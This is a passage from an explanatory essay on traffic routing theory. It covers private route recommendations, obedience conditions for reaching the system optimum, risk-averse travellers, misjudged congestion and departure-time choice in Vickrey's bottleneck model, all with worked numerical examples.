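which simplifies to d² ≥ 0.36. Private advice therefore reaches the system optimum exactly when d is at least 0.6. For smaller d, solving the operator's problem gives a best average of 2.6 − √(0.64 + d²)/4 minutes.

| d | Public information | Best private advice | System optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
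| 0 | 2.400 | 2.400 | 2.395 |
| 0.2 | 2.400 | 2.394 | 2.390 |
| 0.4 | 2.400 | 2.376 | 2.375 |
| 0.6 | 2.400 | 2.350 | 2.350 |
| 0.8 | 2.400 | 2.315 | 2.315 |

The average improves as the second road becomes less predictable, even though that road's mean travel time at any given flow stays the same. A larger d makes each recommendation stronger evidence about the state and increases the time a traveller can expect to lose by ignoring it.

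### When can advice reach the system optimum?

The same calculation works for any two roads with affine travel times and random constant terms. Let road i take b_i + a_i f_i when it carries traffic f_i, and let N be the total traffic.

1. In the system optimum, marginal costs are equal, so b₁ + 2a₁f₁ = b₂ + 2a₂f₂.
2. Halving this equation and rearranging gives T₁ − T₂ = (b₁ − b₂)/2. The difference in travel time is half the difference between the empty roads.
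3. Travellers told to take road 1 therefore obey if the average of f₁(b₁ − b₂) is not positive.
4. The optimal f₁ is (2a₂N − (b₁ − b₂)) / (2(a₁ + a₂)). Substituting it gives the condition

σ² ≥ Δ(2a₂N − Δ),

where Δ is the average of b₁ − b₂ and σ² is its variance. If road 1 is the slower one on average when empty, only this condition matters, since travellers told to take road 2 will obey anyway.

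If the roads take equally long on average when empty, Δ is zero and the operator can always reach the optimum. The larger the average difference, the more the roads' conditions must vary from day to day before anyone will accept the road that is usually slower.

In the running example, an incident steepens the motorway's slope but leaves its constant at 10, against 15 for the side road. Step 2 does not depend on the slopes, so the motorway is 2.5 minutes faster in the system optimum both on normal days and during incidents. Travellers would therefore reject any advice to take the side road, whatever they believed about the state. A more severe incident would not change this as long as the optimum still used both roads.

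A detour changes the constant. Suppose incidents add D minutes to the motorway and do not affect its capacity. The condition then becomes D² + 10D ≥ 375, which holds from D = 15 upwards. With a 15-minute detour, the operator recommends these flows:

| Network state | Told motorway (thousands) | Told side road (thousands) | Motorway (minutes) | Side road (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 20 |
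| Detour | 5 | 5 | 30 | 25 |

A traveller sent to the side road puts the probability of a detour at 1/3 and expects either road to take 21.67 minutes, so is only just willing to follow the advice. The average trip takes 20.00 minutes, compared with 20.33 under any public announcement or none. The 10-minute detour considered earlier is too short for advice to reach the optimum.

### Larger networks

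Ambrogio and colleagues extend the condition beyond two roads. For every pair of routes i and j, the average of z_i(b_i − b_j) must not be positive, where z_i is the optimal flow on route i and b_i its travel time when empty. If this holds for all pairs, private advice reaches the optimum, and if it fails for any pair, no signal can. The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Costs are affine, and the state changes only the constants.
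- All travellers share one origin and one destination.
- The flows on the roads determine the flows on the routes. This is true of parallel roads, for instance.
- The system optimum uses every route in every state.

With more than two parallel roads, equal average times on the empty roads no longer guarantee that the operator can achieve the optimum. The researchers give an example with three roads whose travel times rise equally with traffic, where one disturbance, such as a storm, affects the first two. When it slows the first road by h minutes, it slows the second by wh, and a negative h means unusually good conditions. If w is between 1 and 2, the optimum sends more people to the first road when conditions are good. A traveller told to take that road therefore infers that conditions are good and that the second road is faster, so they switch, and the operator can't achieve the optimum.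 On parallel networks, this problem doesn't arise if conditions on the roads are uncorrelated.

On networks where routes share roads, travellers can still have a reason to ignore the operator's recommendation. In another example, four routes across a seven-road network all take five minutes on average when empty, and only one road is uncertain. When that road slows down, some of its traffic moves to a route that shares a road with route 1, so the operator should send fewer people along route 1. A traveller told to take route 1 can therefore infer that the uncertain road is probably fast, and prefers the route that uses it. Equal and independent conditions are enough to make travellers follow recommendations only if slowing one route never lowers the optimal flow on another.

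### The best advice in the running example

Private advice can still help where the optimum is out of reach. Solving the operator's problem for the running example gives these flows:

| | Motorway, normal day (thousands) | Motorway, incident (thousands) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 8.33 | 4.17 | 20.00 |
| Best private advice | 7.88 | 4.51 | 19.92 |
| System optimum | 7.50 | 3.75 | 19.81 |

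The best rule closes 44% of the gap between full information and the system optimum. On normal days it moves traffic towards the optimum and shortens the average trip by about 10 seconds. During incidents it moves traffic away from the optimum, leaving more travellers in the jam than full information would and making the average trip 15 seconds longer. The motorway then takes 28.1 minutes and the side road 26.0. This time saving during incidents makes travellers willing to accept the side road on normal days, when it is slower.

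Commitment matters because the operator has a reason to break this rule. Once an incident has happened, sending only 3,750 travellers to the motorway would shorten that day's average trip by 21 seconds. But if travellers expected the operator to do this, they would know the motorway was faster than the side road in both states and would stop obeying. An operator that could not commit to the rule would have to rely on its reputation.

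### Why public signals fall short

A public message gives all travellers the same information, so if they use both roads, they must expect both to take equally long. The system optimum requires different flows in different states, so a public message could produce it only by revealing the state. Travel times on the two roads would then have to be equal in every state, but by step 2 above, they are equal at the optimum only if the empty roads also take equally long.

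For the running example, the best public signal is full information, because the equilibrium travel time is a concave function of the belief in an incident. Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como use private signals in *Information design in Bayesian routing games* because public ones cannot generally achieve the optimum. One simple private signal is to give full information to only some travellers. Informing 37.5% of travellers brought the average travel time to 19.99 minutes, so most of the gain from private advice comes from choosing the recommendations more carefully.

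In many real systems, information is partly public, somewhere between a road sign and a personal message, because friends compare routes and passengers share phones. Zhang (2022), in *Incentive Design for Large Congestion Games*, studies a planner who designs what travellers learn about incidents, weather and road works. The equilibrium concept includes how public that information is.

### When only some travellers receive advice

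Few operators can reach every driver. A report for Caltrans, California's transport department, models a case where all travellers share a prior but only a fixed fraction receive private recommendations. The rest choose their routes from the prior alone.

With the 15-minute detour, that fraction is one half. At the system optimum, travellers without advice expect 20 minutes on the motorway and 21 on the side road, so they all take the motorway. The optimum has at least 5 thousand travellers on the motorway in either state, so the operator can achieve it by directing the others, as long as no more than 5 thousand go without advice. If exactly half receive advice, the operator divides them equally between the roads on normal days and sends them all to the side road when there is a detour.

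Persuading that half to sign up is difficult because those who follow the advice average 20 minutes, the same as those who never look at it and always take the motorway. The two averages are equal whenever the obedience condition for the side road holds with equality, as it also does for the best rule in the running example. The operator has used all the value of the information to change the flows, so the people who follow the advice gain nothing from it.

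### Protecting a residential street

An operator may care about more than travel time. Suppose the side road runs past houses and a school, and the city wants no more than 5 thousand vehicles on it even during incidents. Under full information, 5.83 thousand use it.

In the running example, the operator can recommend the flows in the table for the 15-minute detour, sending 7.5 thousand vehicles to the motorway on normal days and 5 thousand during incidents. Travel times also match the table, because 5 thousand vehicles on the damaged motorway take 30 minutes. Travellers follow the advice, the side road stays within its limit, and the average trip still takes 20.00 minutes. However, the side road carries 2.5 thousand vehicles on normal days instead of 1.67 thousand. Advice can lower the road's peak traffic, but here it raises the average from 2.5 to 3.0 thousand.

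A limit can also be too strict. If nobody knows the state, 3,060 travellers take the side road every day, and no obedient rule can keep traffic there below that level in both states. The operator can achieve the lowest peak on the side road by staying silent, but this lengthens the average trip to 21.11 minutes.

### How hard is it to find good advice?

For two roads with affine travel times, finding the best rule is a convex problem small enough to solve by hand. With three or more roads, the obedience conditions contain products of flows on different roads, so the problem is generally not convex.

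Randomising between flows within a state enlarges the operator's problem, but Koessler and colleagues show that an optimal rule needs at most S(k² + 1) different flows for S states and k routes. With two states and ten routes, the operator would have to find up to 202 flows.

In *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021) study a finite number of players who each choose one resource, like drivers choosing between parallel roads. They find efficient algorithms for the best public and private signals when the number of roads is fixed, and show that the problem becomes intractable when there are many roads. Ambrogio and colleagues leave open a further problem for general networks. If many combinations of route flows produce the same optimal road flows, the operator must work out which combinations, if any, travellers would follow.

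### Could travellers settle on a different equilibrium?

Obedience guarantees that following the advice is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In many games, people may coordinate on a different equilibrium, and preventing this can require signals with infinitely many messages.

Congestion makes this much easier, because the equilibrium flow is unique if travel times strictly increase with traffic. Any recommended flows that satisfy obedience are then that equilibrium. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026) call this full implementation and prove it for parallel roads in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*. Massicot (2025) obtained related results in a dissertation, using infinitely many signals.

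The result is reassuring because the best rules often leave travellers indifferent. In the running example, those told to take the side road expect 21.9 minutes on either road, so any one of them could switch without losing time. But if many did, the motorway would slow down and they would want to switch back.

Koessler and colleagues divide travellers into equal groups and send the same recommendation to everyone in a group, so the operator does not need a separate message for each person. In the running example, the best rule sends 7.9 thousand travellers to the motorway on normal days and 4.5 thousand during incidents, after rounding. With 100 groups of 100 travellers, the operator can achieve this by sending 79 randomly chosen groups to the motorway on normal days and 45 during incidents. If the flows are not exact fractions of the total, the operator can approximate them as closely as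 desired by using more groups.

If travel times on some roads do not rise with traffic, there may be several equilibria, but under a given signal they all have the same expected total travel time. Which one occurs therefore does not matter to an operator who cares only about that total, though it might matter to one who wants to protect a particular street. This guarantee does not hold where people benefit from company. In the El Farol bar, the mediator's advice allows less efficient equilibria as well as the good one.

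### Travellers with different priors

All these results assume that travellers agree on how often incidents happen, and the best rule depends heavily on that assumption. If the rule leaves travellers who are told to take the side road indifferent between following and ignoring the advice when the probability of an incident is 0.2, anyone who thinks incidents are slightly rarer will ignore it.

*Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* addresses this problem for parallel roads with affine costs. It requires obedience for every belief within some distance of the operator's prior, so travellers with different beliefs in that range will all prefer to follow the advice if the others do. This stricter requirement leaves the operator fewer rules to choose from, so the best average travel time cannot improve and may get worse.

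In the running example, some tolerance is cheap:

| Motorway flow, normal / incident (thousands) | Average trip (minutes) | Beliefs in an incident for which everyone obeys |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 / 4.5 | 19.92 | 20% to 53% |
| 8.0 / 4.5 | 19.94 | 15% to 47% |
| 8.33 / 4.17 | 20.00 | Any |

Sending another 100 travellers to the motorway on normal days adds about a second per trip and keeps the advice credible to people who put the risk as low as 15.4%. The last row recommends the Wardrop equilibrium for each state. Travellers have good reason to follow that advice whatever they believe about the risk, because the recommended road is never slower than the other.

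An operator who cannot recommend those equilibrium flows, perhaps because they would put too much traffic on a residential street, may have no margin. In one example from the paper, the only permitted advice is to take road 1, which takes no time in the first state and two minutes in the second. Road 2 takes two minutes in the first state and one minute in the second. Travellers follow the advice only if they think the first state has a probability of at least 1/3. If the prior is exactly 1/3, any disagreement leaves the operator with no advice that everyone will follow.

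The paper also reports simulations with five roads, five states and six permitted patterns of traffic. As the range of beliefs widened, the loss in performance from requiring robustness grew and varied more between networks, and some networks had no obedient rule left. Even robust obedience does not restore full implementation, because without a shared prior there may be no potential function to guarantee uniqueness.

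### Travellers who ignore small gains

Many drivers would not switch roads to save a minute. In *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, Massicot and Langbort (2024) study travellers who accept any route within some margin of the fastest. They ask how much the resulting travel times can differ from those of an ordinary equilibrium when road conditions are random.

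Such indifference could help the operator. In the running example, travellers would disobey the system-optimal recommendations only because the motorway is 2.5 minutes faster. If they ignored gains of up to 2.5 minutes, they would be willing to follow those recommendations, and the average trip would take 19.81 minutes.

But the same travellers would also tolerate worse flows. If the operator announces the state and gives no further advice, any motorway flow between 7.5 and 9.17 thousand is stable on a normal day, and any flow between 3.75 and 4.58 thousand is stable during an incident. The average trip could take anything from 19.81 to 20.56 minutes. At worst, it would take 34 seconds longer than in the ordinary equilibrium, which is three times the most it could save. Recommendations might steer people towards the better end of this range, but indifference alone would not.

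### Are private signals optimal?

*Private policies are not optimal in network routing games* (Massicot and Langbort, 2025) is compatible with the positive results if its title means that private advice does not always reach the system optimum. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that private advice reaches the optimum under certain conditions, and the running example, which violates them, is a case where it cannot. The title would be wrong if it meant that private advice never reaches the optimum, because it does so with the 15-minute detour.

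The private recommendations considered so far also might not be optimal, because they fix the number of travellers on each road once the state is known. Ambrogio and colleagues point out that, in general, the operator might do better with a lottery over flows, which combines private recommendations with a random element that affects everyone.

Whether a lottery can help depends on the shape of the travel-time curves. Koessler and colleagues prove that it cannot help with two roads whose travel times are affine in flow, because replacing the lottery with its average flow in each state keeps travellers obedient and does not lengthen the average trip. The proof fails for curves that steepen as traffic grows. On a road that follows the BPR curve, alternating between half and one and a half times the usual flow multiplies the average congestion delay by 2.6. That makes the road less tempting to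 travellers who have been told to avoid it, so the operator might be able to send more of them elsewhere. It also slows those who use the road, so the lottery is worthwhile only if the benefit of diverting more travellers outweighs the added delay.

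## How do travellers choose when they dislike unreliable travel times?

When nobody in the two-road example knows the state, the side road takes 21.1 minutes every day. The motorway takes the same time on average, but 37.8 minutes during an incident. A traveller who sets out 25 minutes before their train leaves always catches it by the side road but misses it about once a week by the motorway. In a model where travellers minimise expected time, this person is indifferent between the two roads.

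Many people allow extra time for important trips. *A Mean-Risk Model for the Stochastic Traffic Assignment Problem* (Nikolova and Stier-Moses, 2011) cites a report that recommended adding about 30% to the average travel time in Los Angeles and 40% in Chicago. If the departure time is fixed, travellers can only protect themselves by choosing a more reliable route.

### Three ways to count unreliability

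Let T be the travel time on a route, E[T] its mean and σ its standard deviation. Three measures of a route's cost are common:

- the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, E[T] + γσ
- the mean plus a multiple of the variance, E[T] + γσ²
- a time budget, the smallest b for which the trip takes at most b minutes with a chosen probability α, such as 95%

The weight γ expresses how much travellers dislike risk. In equilibrium, every used route has the lowest cost by the chosen measure.

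When γ multiplies the standard deviation, it is a plain number. A weight of 0.5 makes a standard deviation of 10 minutes as bad as a trip that is 5 minutes longer on average. When γ multiplies the variance, which is in minutes squared, it has units of 1/minute, and a reasonable value is hard to choose. The time budget suits a traveller with a deadline, such as a train to catch. If travel times follow a normal distribution, the budget equals the mean plus the weight times the standard deviation, so a weight of 0.5 gives a 69% chance of arriving within the budget, and a weight of 1.64 gives 95%.

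Travel times on a road with occasional incidents are far from normally distributed. In the running example, if travellers want to be at most 80% sure of keeping within their travel time budget, they can ignore incidents, and 8.33 thousand take the motorway. If they want to be more than 80% sure, they plan as if there were an incident every day, and 4.17 thousand take it. The average trip takes 22.50 minutes in both cases, 1.39 minutes more than if everyone minimised expected travel time.

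A time budget also does not account for how late travellers are when they exceed it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2013), in *Alpha-reliable combined mean traffic equilibrium model with stochastic travel times*, therefore combine the average time of trips within the budget with the average time of those that exceed it. They report that giving more weight to trips over the budget is better for networks with little congestion and risk, and that giving more weight to trips within it is better for networks with a lot of both.

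The other two measures can favour a route that is never faster. Suppose one route takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability and another always takes 40. The first has a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10, so anyone with a weight above 1 on the standard deviation prefers the second. This looks irrational for a commuter, but Nikolova and Stier-Moses suggest it could make sense for an intercity bus that has nowhere to park if it arrives early.

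### Caution in the running example

The motorway's slope has a mean of 1.6, as before, and a standard deviation of 1.2. With x thousand travellers on the motorway, the trip takes 10 + 1.6x minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2x. The side road has no uncertainty. If travellers put a weight of 0.5 on the standard deviation, the equilibrium condition is

10 + 1.6x + 0.5 × 1.2x = 15 + 2(10 − x),

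which gives x = 5.95, down from 6.94 when they care only about the mean. The motorway now takes 19.5 minutes on average and the side road 23.1, so people on the side road accept 3.6 extra minutes in exchange for certainty.

The average travel time over all travellers nevertheless falls from 21.11 minutes to 20.97. When travellers minimised expected time, too many of them used the motorway, where a planner who knew only the prior would have put 6.25 thousand. Caution discourages use of the unreliable road, as a toll would, which lowers the average here because that road was overused.

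| Weight on the standard deviation | Motorway (thousands) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.94 | 21.11 |
| 0.33 | 6.25 | 20.94 |
| 0.5 | 5.95 | 20.97 |
| 0.75 | 5.56 | 21.11 |
| 1 | 5.21 | 21.33 |
| 2 | 4.17 | 22.50 |

A weight of one third happens to produce the planner's flow. Above 0.75, travellers avoid the motorway so much that the average trip takes longer than it would without any caution.

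Caution also changes how much time information saves. When everyone knows the state, there is no uncertainty to avoid, so the average trip takes 20.00 minutes whatever the weight. Announcing incidents therefore saves 0.97 minutes per trip with a weight of 0.5 and 2.50 minutes with a weight of 2.

### Which measures add up along a route?

In the running example each route is a single road, but on a route made up of several roads, travellers have to combine the risks of each. If delays on these roads are independent, their variances add up, but their standard deviations and time budgets do not. Two roads with standard deviations of 3 and 4 minutes have variances of 9 and 16, which sum to 25, so the whole route has a standard deviation of 5 minutes. This is less than the 7 minutes from adding the standard deviations because a long delay on one road often coincides with a short one on the other.

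Putting weight on the standard deviation of travel time can lead to odd choices. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (Cominetti and Torrico, 2013) gives an example in which a driver can start on either of two roads. Both lead to the same junction, from which a single road continues to the destination. All travel times are independent and normally distributed, and the driver puts a weight of 1 on the standard deviation.

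| | Mean | Variance | Cost to the junction | Cost to the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First road | 11 | 1 | 12.00 | 22.73 |
| Second road | 10 | 5 | 12.24 | 22.65 |
| Final road | 10 | 2 | – | – |

A driver whose trip ends at the junction prefers the first road, and one who continues prefers the second, although the final road is the same whichever they choose and its delays are independent of the earlier ones. Because the travel times are normally distributed, the same reversal occurs when drivers choose the road with the smallest time budget that gives them an 84% probability of arriving on time.

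Cominetti and Torrico show that, within several broad classes of preferences, only the entropic risk measures avoid such reversals. These measures have the form (1/β) ln E[exp(βT)], where T is the travel time and a positive β represents caution. When travel times are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

All of this assumes that delays on different roads are independent, which is reasonable for crashes but a poor assumption for snow. If two roads always slow down together and in proportion, their standard deviations add up but their variances do not. Standard deviations of 3 and 4 then give a total of 7, so the variance is 49 rather than 9 + 16 = 25. Nikolova and Stier-Moses note that modellers can represent correlations between nearby roads by modifying the network, but a storm that covers a whole city is harder to model.

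### Existence, uniqueness and computation

If delays on different roads are independent, travellers who use the mean-variance measure choose routes as if each road's travel time were its mean plus γ times its variance. If this sum rises with traffic on the road, Beckmann's potential still guarantees an equilibrium with unique road flows, which standard software can compute.

The other measures must be calculated for each whole route. In *Wardrop Equilibria with Risk-Averse Users*, Ordóñez and Stier-Moses (2010) study the case in which variability does not depend on traffic, as with the wait at a red light. Each route then has a fixed safety margin, which travellers add to its expected time. The equilibrium minimises Beckmann's function plus the sum of each route's margin times its flow. An equilibrium always exists, and road flows are unique if expected travel times strictly increase with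 traffic.

This equilibrium is hard to compute because a large network has an enormous number of routes. Ordinary route finders build the best route piece by piece, which can fail here because, as the junction example shows, the best way to a midpoint can depend on the rest of the trip. For the mean plus standard deviation, the best algorithm that Nikolova and Stier-Moses cite has a running time between polynomial and exponential in the number of junctions.

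Ordóñez and Stier-Moses therefore test two approximations to the time-budget equilibrium. The simpler one adds a fixed fraction of each road's largest possible delay, ignoring that delays partly cancel out. The other assumes that only a limited number of roads have their largest delay at once. For example, a driver who passes ten traffic lights might assume that three turn red at the worst moment and the rest are green. In their experiments, both approximations came closer to the time-budget equilibrium than a model that ignored uncertainty.

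Variability often depends on traffic. In the running example, the motorway's standard deviation is proportional to the number of vehicles on it. Nikolova and Stier-Moses prove that an equilibrium still exists, because route costs are continuous, but in general there is no potential function. A potential function requires an extra traveller on route A to add as much to the cost of route B as an extra traveller on B adds to the cost of A. Suppose the two routes share a road, the rest of route A is perfectly reliable, and the rest of route B has a standard deviation of 4 minutes. If more traffic raises the shared road's standard deviation from 3 to 4 minutes, A's standard deviation also rises from 3 to 4 minutes, but B's rises only from 5 to 5.66. The two effects differ, so no single function can represent both routes' costs.

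Nikolova and Stier-Moses prove that the equilibrium is unique only for travellers who ignore risk or care only about risk, and only when the mean and standard deviation of travel time strictly increase with traffic. They leave the cases in between open. The problem does not arise on parallel roads, where each route is a single road, so 5.95 thousand is the only equilibrium in the running example. With a finite number of players, an equilibrium in which no one randomises always exists if variability is fixed, but may not exist if variability depends on traffic.

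### When caution makes everyone slower

Caution shortened the average trip in the running example because the unreliable road had too much traffic. It lengthens the average trip when the reliable road is the crowded one. Suppose a reliable road takes 30 minutes multiplied by the share of travellers who use it. An unreliable road takes 20 minutes on average however many people use it, and travellers dislike its unreliability as much as 10 extra minutes of travel.

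Travellers who cared only about mean travel time would put two thirds of the traffic on the reliable road, and everyone would average 20 minutes. Cautious travellers all take the reliable road and spend 30 minutes. This is worse even by their own measure, which would have averaged 23.3 if they had split as in the first case, with 20 for the two thirds on the reliable road and 30 for the rest.

Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2018), in *Risk-Averse Selfish Routing*, study how large this loss can be. They define the price of risk aversion as the worst-case ratio of total expected travel time when travellers are cautious to the total when they care only about the mean. They leave the risk penalty out of both totals because a planner cares about long-run averages. For travellers who use the mean-variance measure with the same γ and share one origin and destination, the price is at most

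1 + γκη.

Here κ is the largest ratio of the variance of travel time to its mean on any road in the cautious equilibrium, and η depends on the layout of the network. The bound holds for travel-time functions of any shape. If κ were unbounded, the loss could be arbitrarily large.

On series-parallel networks, which include parallel roads, η is 1. The last example reaches the bound exactly, since γκ is 10/20 and the average trip is 1.5 times as long. For parallel roads the proof is short:

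1. Total traffic is the same in both equilibria. At least one road that was in use without caution therefore carries no more traffic with it.
2. The average time on that road is at most M, the average trip time without caution.
3. Its variance is at most κ times its mean, so its cost to a cautious traveller is at most (1 + γκ)M.
4. Cautious travellers choose the road with the lowest cost, so nobody's cost exceeds this amount. Their average travel time, which leaves out the penalty, cannot exceed it either.

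On other networks, every route may include a road that got busier. The proof then joins pieces of different routes, going forward along roads that did not get busier and backward along roads that did. Each forward piece can add γκ to the ratio. The number of forward pieces, η, is at most about half the number of junctions, counting the origin and destination.

The loss doubles in the network behind Braess's paradox. Here, each of the two routes combines a short feeder road with a long, unreliable one. Drivers who take the link between the routes use both feeders and avoid both unreliable roads.

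| Road | Average time (minutes) | Risk penalty (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Each feeder | 0 with up to half the traffic, rising to 5 with all of it | 0 |
| Each unreliable road | 20 | 5 |
| Link | 20 | 0 |

Without caution, travellers split evenly between the two original routes and spend 20 minutes. Cautious travellers all take the link to avoid the unreliable roads, which slows each feeder to 5 minutes, so the trip takes 30. The penalty is a quarter of the mean travel time on the unreliable roads, but the average trip is 50% longer. Lianeas, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2015), in *Asymptotically tight bounds for inefficiency in risk-averse selfish routing*, use larger networks built from copies of this one to prove that the worst case grows in proportion to the number of junctions.

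Risk aversion can also reduce total delay on the same layout. In an example from *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Autonomous Vehicles in Stochastic Congestion Games* (2020), travellers who minimise expected time all take the middle route. With everyone on it, its travel time varies more than those of the two outer routes, and it has a 1/4 chance of being the fastest, compared with 3/8 for each outer route. Travellers who prefer the route most likely to be fastest therefore move to the outer routes, and total delay falls.

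The bound based on the number of junctions is far too loose to be useful for a real city. If γκ is 0.1, it allows the average trip to become 4.2 times as long on a network with 64 junctions. A second bound depends on the travel-time functions instead of the layout. For affine functions, it is 4/3 × (1 + γκ), or 1.47 when γκ is 0.1, on any network with one origin and one destination. With many origins and destinations, the worst case over all travel-time functions can grow exponentially with the number of junctions.

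Less is known about the standard deviation. In *The Burden of Risk Aversion in Mean-Risk Selfish Routing*, Nikolova and Stier-Moses (2014) prove the corresponding bounds for series-parallel networks and for the Braess network, with κ as the largest ratio of standard deviation to mean. An upper bound for general networks was still an open problem in the 2018 paper. In the running example with a weight of 0.5, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.37 on the motorway, so caution could lengthen the average trip by at most 18%, though it shortens the trip by 0.7%.

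### Travellers who misjudge congestion

Travellers may also overestimate how much traffic will slow them down, or dislike sitting in a queue more than driving on an open road. Sekar, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks*, model both by multiplying the congestion part of every road's cost by a factor r. A road that really takes ax + b minutes then seems to take rax + b. If all travellers have the same r and costs are affine, the following holds on any network, with any number of origins and destinations:

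- If r is between 1 and 2, total travel time is never higher than with accurate estimates.
- If r is below 1, total travel time is never lower.
- If r is exactly 2, the equilibrium is the system optimum.

The last result holds because doubling the congestion delay turns an affine road's travel time into its marginal cost. In the running example without information, doubling the delay brings the motorway flow to 6.25 thousand, which is the planner's choice, and the average trip to 20.94 minutes. Halving the delay puts 8.33 thousand on the motorway and lengthens the average trip to 22.50 minutes.

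The guarantee for r between 1 and 2 does not apply to risk aversion because it requires the same factor on every road. A weight of 0.5 on the standard deviation multiplies the motorway's average congestion delay by 1.375 and leaves the side road's unchanged. Whether such an uneven penalty helps depends on which road was overused.

With r above 2, total travel time can rise or fall. Suppose one road takes as many minutes as the share of travellers on it and the other always takes two minutes. With accurate estimates, everyone takes the first road and spends one minute, which is the lowest possible average. With r = 4, half the travellers switch to the second road, and the average rises to 1.25 minutes. The limit on r is higher for steeper curves. If the congestion delay on every road grows with the same power d of the flow, r can reach d + 1 without increasing total travel time, or 5 for the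 BPR curve.

Results are weaker if only some travellers overestimate congestion. Sekar and colleagues consider two groups making the same trip, one that overestimates congestion, with r between 1 and 2, and one that estimates it accurately. The overestimates cannot raise total travel time on linearly independent networks joined in series, the same layouts that rule out the informational Braess's paradox, but they can raise it on some other series-parallel networks. On every series-parallel network, the travellers with accurate estimates are at least as well off as they would be if everyone judged congestion correctly.

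## What changes when travellers can shift their departure time or reroute on the way?

The models so far assume that every traveller sets out at a fixed time and keeps to one route. Real travellers can leave earlier if they fear a delay, or change route if they meet one. Both options affect how much information is worth and create new ways for it to cause harm.

### The bottleneck model

The economist William Vickrey proposed the standard model of departure times in 1969. Everyone passes one bottleneck, which lets through at most s vehicles an hour. If vehicles arrive faster than that, they queue and pass in order of arrival. Everyone wants to reach work at the same time, and each traveller chooses when to leave to minimise their total cost, which is α for each minute in the queue, β for each minute early and γ for each minute late. In equilibrium, nobody can lower their cost by leaving at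 another time, which is Wardrop's condition applied to departure times instead of routes.

Small (2015), in *The Bottleneck Model*, gives β = 0.5α and γ = 2α as the usual approximation to his own 1982 estimates. With these ratios, arriving a minute early is as bad for a traveller as half a minute of queueing, and arriving a minute late is as bad as two minutes of queueing.

Suppose 10,000 people start work at 9:00 and must pass a bottleneck with a capacity of 5,000 an hour. The rest of the drive takes no time.

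1. The bottleneck works at capacity from the first arrival to the last, so the rush lasts N/s = 120 minutes.
2. The first traveller meets no queue. Neither does the last, who could otherwise leave later and still arrive at the same time.
3. These two therefore pay only for being early or late. If the first arrives a minutes early, their costs are equal when 0.5a = 2(120 − a), which gives a = 96.
4. Everyone's cost is therefore 48 minutes. The traveller who arrives exactly on time pays all of it in the queue, having left at 8:12.

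In general, the cost per traveller is

βγ/(β + γ) × N/s.

On average, half of this is queueing and half is the inconvenience of arriving early or late, so measuring only delays leaves out half the cost of congestion. The queue is wasteful because a planner could remove it, without changing when people reach work, by releasing travellers at exactly 5,000 an hour. The average cost would then fall to 24 minutes.

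### Capacity that varies from day to day

Suppose that on 20% of days an incident halves the capacity for the whole rush, so the bottleneck needs 240 minutes to clear everyone. If travellers know before they leave whether there is an incident, the formula applies to each day separately. The cost is 48 minutes on normal days and 96 on incident days, an average of 57.6.

Lindsey (1995), in *Optimal Departure Scheduling for the Morning Rush Hour When Capacity Is Uncertain*, sets out the equilibrium when travellers know only the probabilities. Here the last traveller leaves at exactly 9:00. Leaving a minute later would cost two minutes of lateness on the 80% of days without an incident, and would save only a minute of queueing on the rest. If the first traveller leaves a minutes before 9:00, the last one meets a queue of 240 − a minutes during an incident. Each of those minutes costs three, one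 for queueing and two for lateness. The first and last travellers have equal costs when

0.5a = 0.2 × 3 × (240 − a),

so a = 130.9 and the expected cost is 65.5 minutes.

| Average cost (minutes of queueing) | Normal day | Incident day | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 47.1 | 138.8 | 65.5 |
| Full information | 48.0 | 96.0 | 57.6 |

As in the choice between two roads, the whole gain from information comes on incident days, and informed travellers do slightly worse on normal ones. Uninformed travellers start leaving at 6:49, compared with 7:24 if incidents never happened. *Congestion Behavior and Tolls in a Bottleneck Model with Stochastic Capacity* likewise finds that variable capacity raises the mean cost of a trip and lengthens the peak.

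The full gain is possible only if the news comes very early, because the first travellers leave at 5:48 when they know there is an incident that day. Lindsey considers it reasonable to assume that capacity stays constant all morning for road works and weather, but less so for car accidents.

Extra capacity on good days may not benefit travellers who lack information. The equation for a above does not contain the normal capacity, because the last traveller meets no queue on a normal day. Raising the normal capacity from 5 to 6 thousand an hour would leave uninformed travellers' expected cost at 65.5 minutes, but would lower informed travellers' expected cost by 6.4 minutes. Lindsey concludes more generally that adding capacity only in the most favourable states does not help uninformed travellers.

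A planner who also didn't know the state of the road would reverse the pattern of departures. In equilibrium, travellers leave at 8.3 thousand an hour at first and at 2.5 thousand an hour by the end. By Lindsey's formulas, the planner would start at 2.5 thousand, the capacity on the worst days, and finish at 5 thousand. The planner would start slowly because a queue delays everyone who sets out after it forms, and near the end few travellers are still to come.

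### When a forecast makes the rush hour worse

De Palma, Arnott and Lindsey (1991) questioned whether information systems necessarily reduce congestion. In their model, commuters choose a departure time and one of two routes with random capacities. Telling all drivers the exact capacities lowers expected costs, but imperfect information may not lower them, because drivers may change their departure times in ways that worsen congestion.

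This can happen even with a single road if the forecast gives false alarms. Suppose a morning forecast gives a warning on every day with an incident and on half of all normal days. Over 100 days there are 60 warnings, 20 of them correct. After a warning, the probability of an incident is 1/3, and the same equation with 1/3 in place of 0.2 gives a = 160 and a cost of 80 minutes. Without a warning, travellers know that the road is normal, and the cost is 48 minutes. The average cost is 67.2 minutes, 1.7 more than with no forecast.

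| Type of day | Days in 100 | Cost without forecast | Cost with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, warning | 20 | 138.8 | 121.1 |
| Normal, warning | 40 | 47.1 | 59.4 |
| Normal, no warning | 40 | 47.1 | 48.0 |

The forecast helps when it correctly predicts an incident. But when the alarm is false, people still leave up to 160 minutes before work, and most arrive far too early. No single traveller can avoid this by ignoring the warning, because anyone who leaves later joins the back of the queue if the incident is real.

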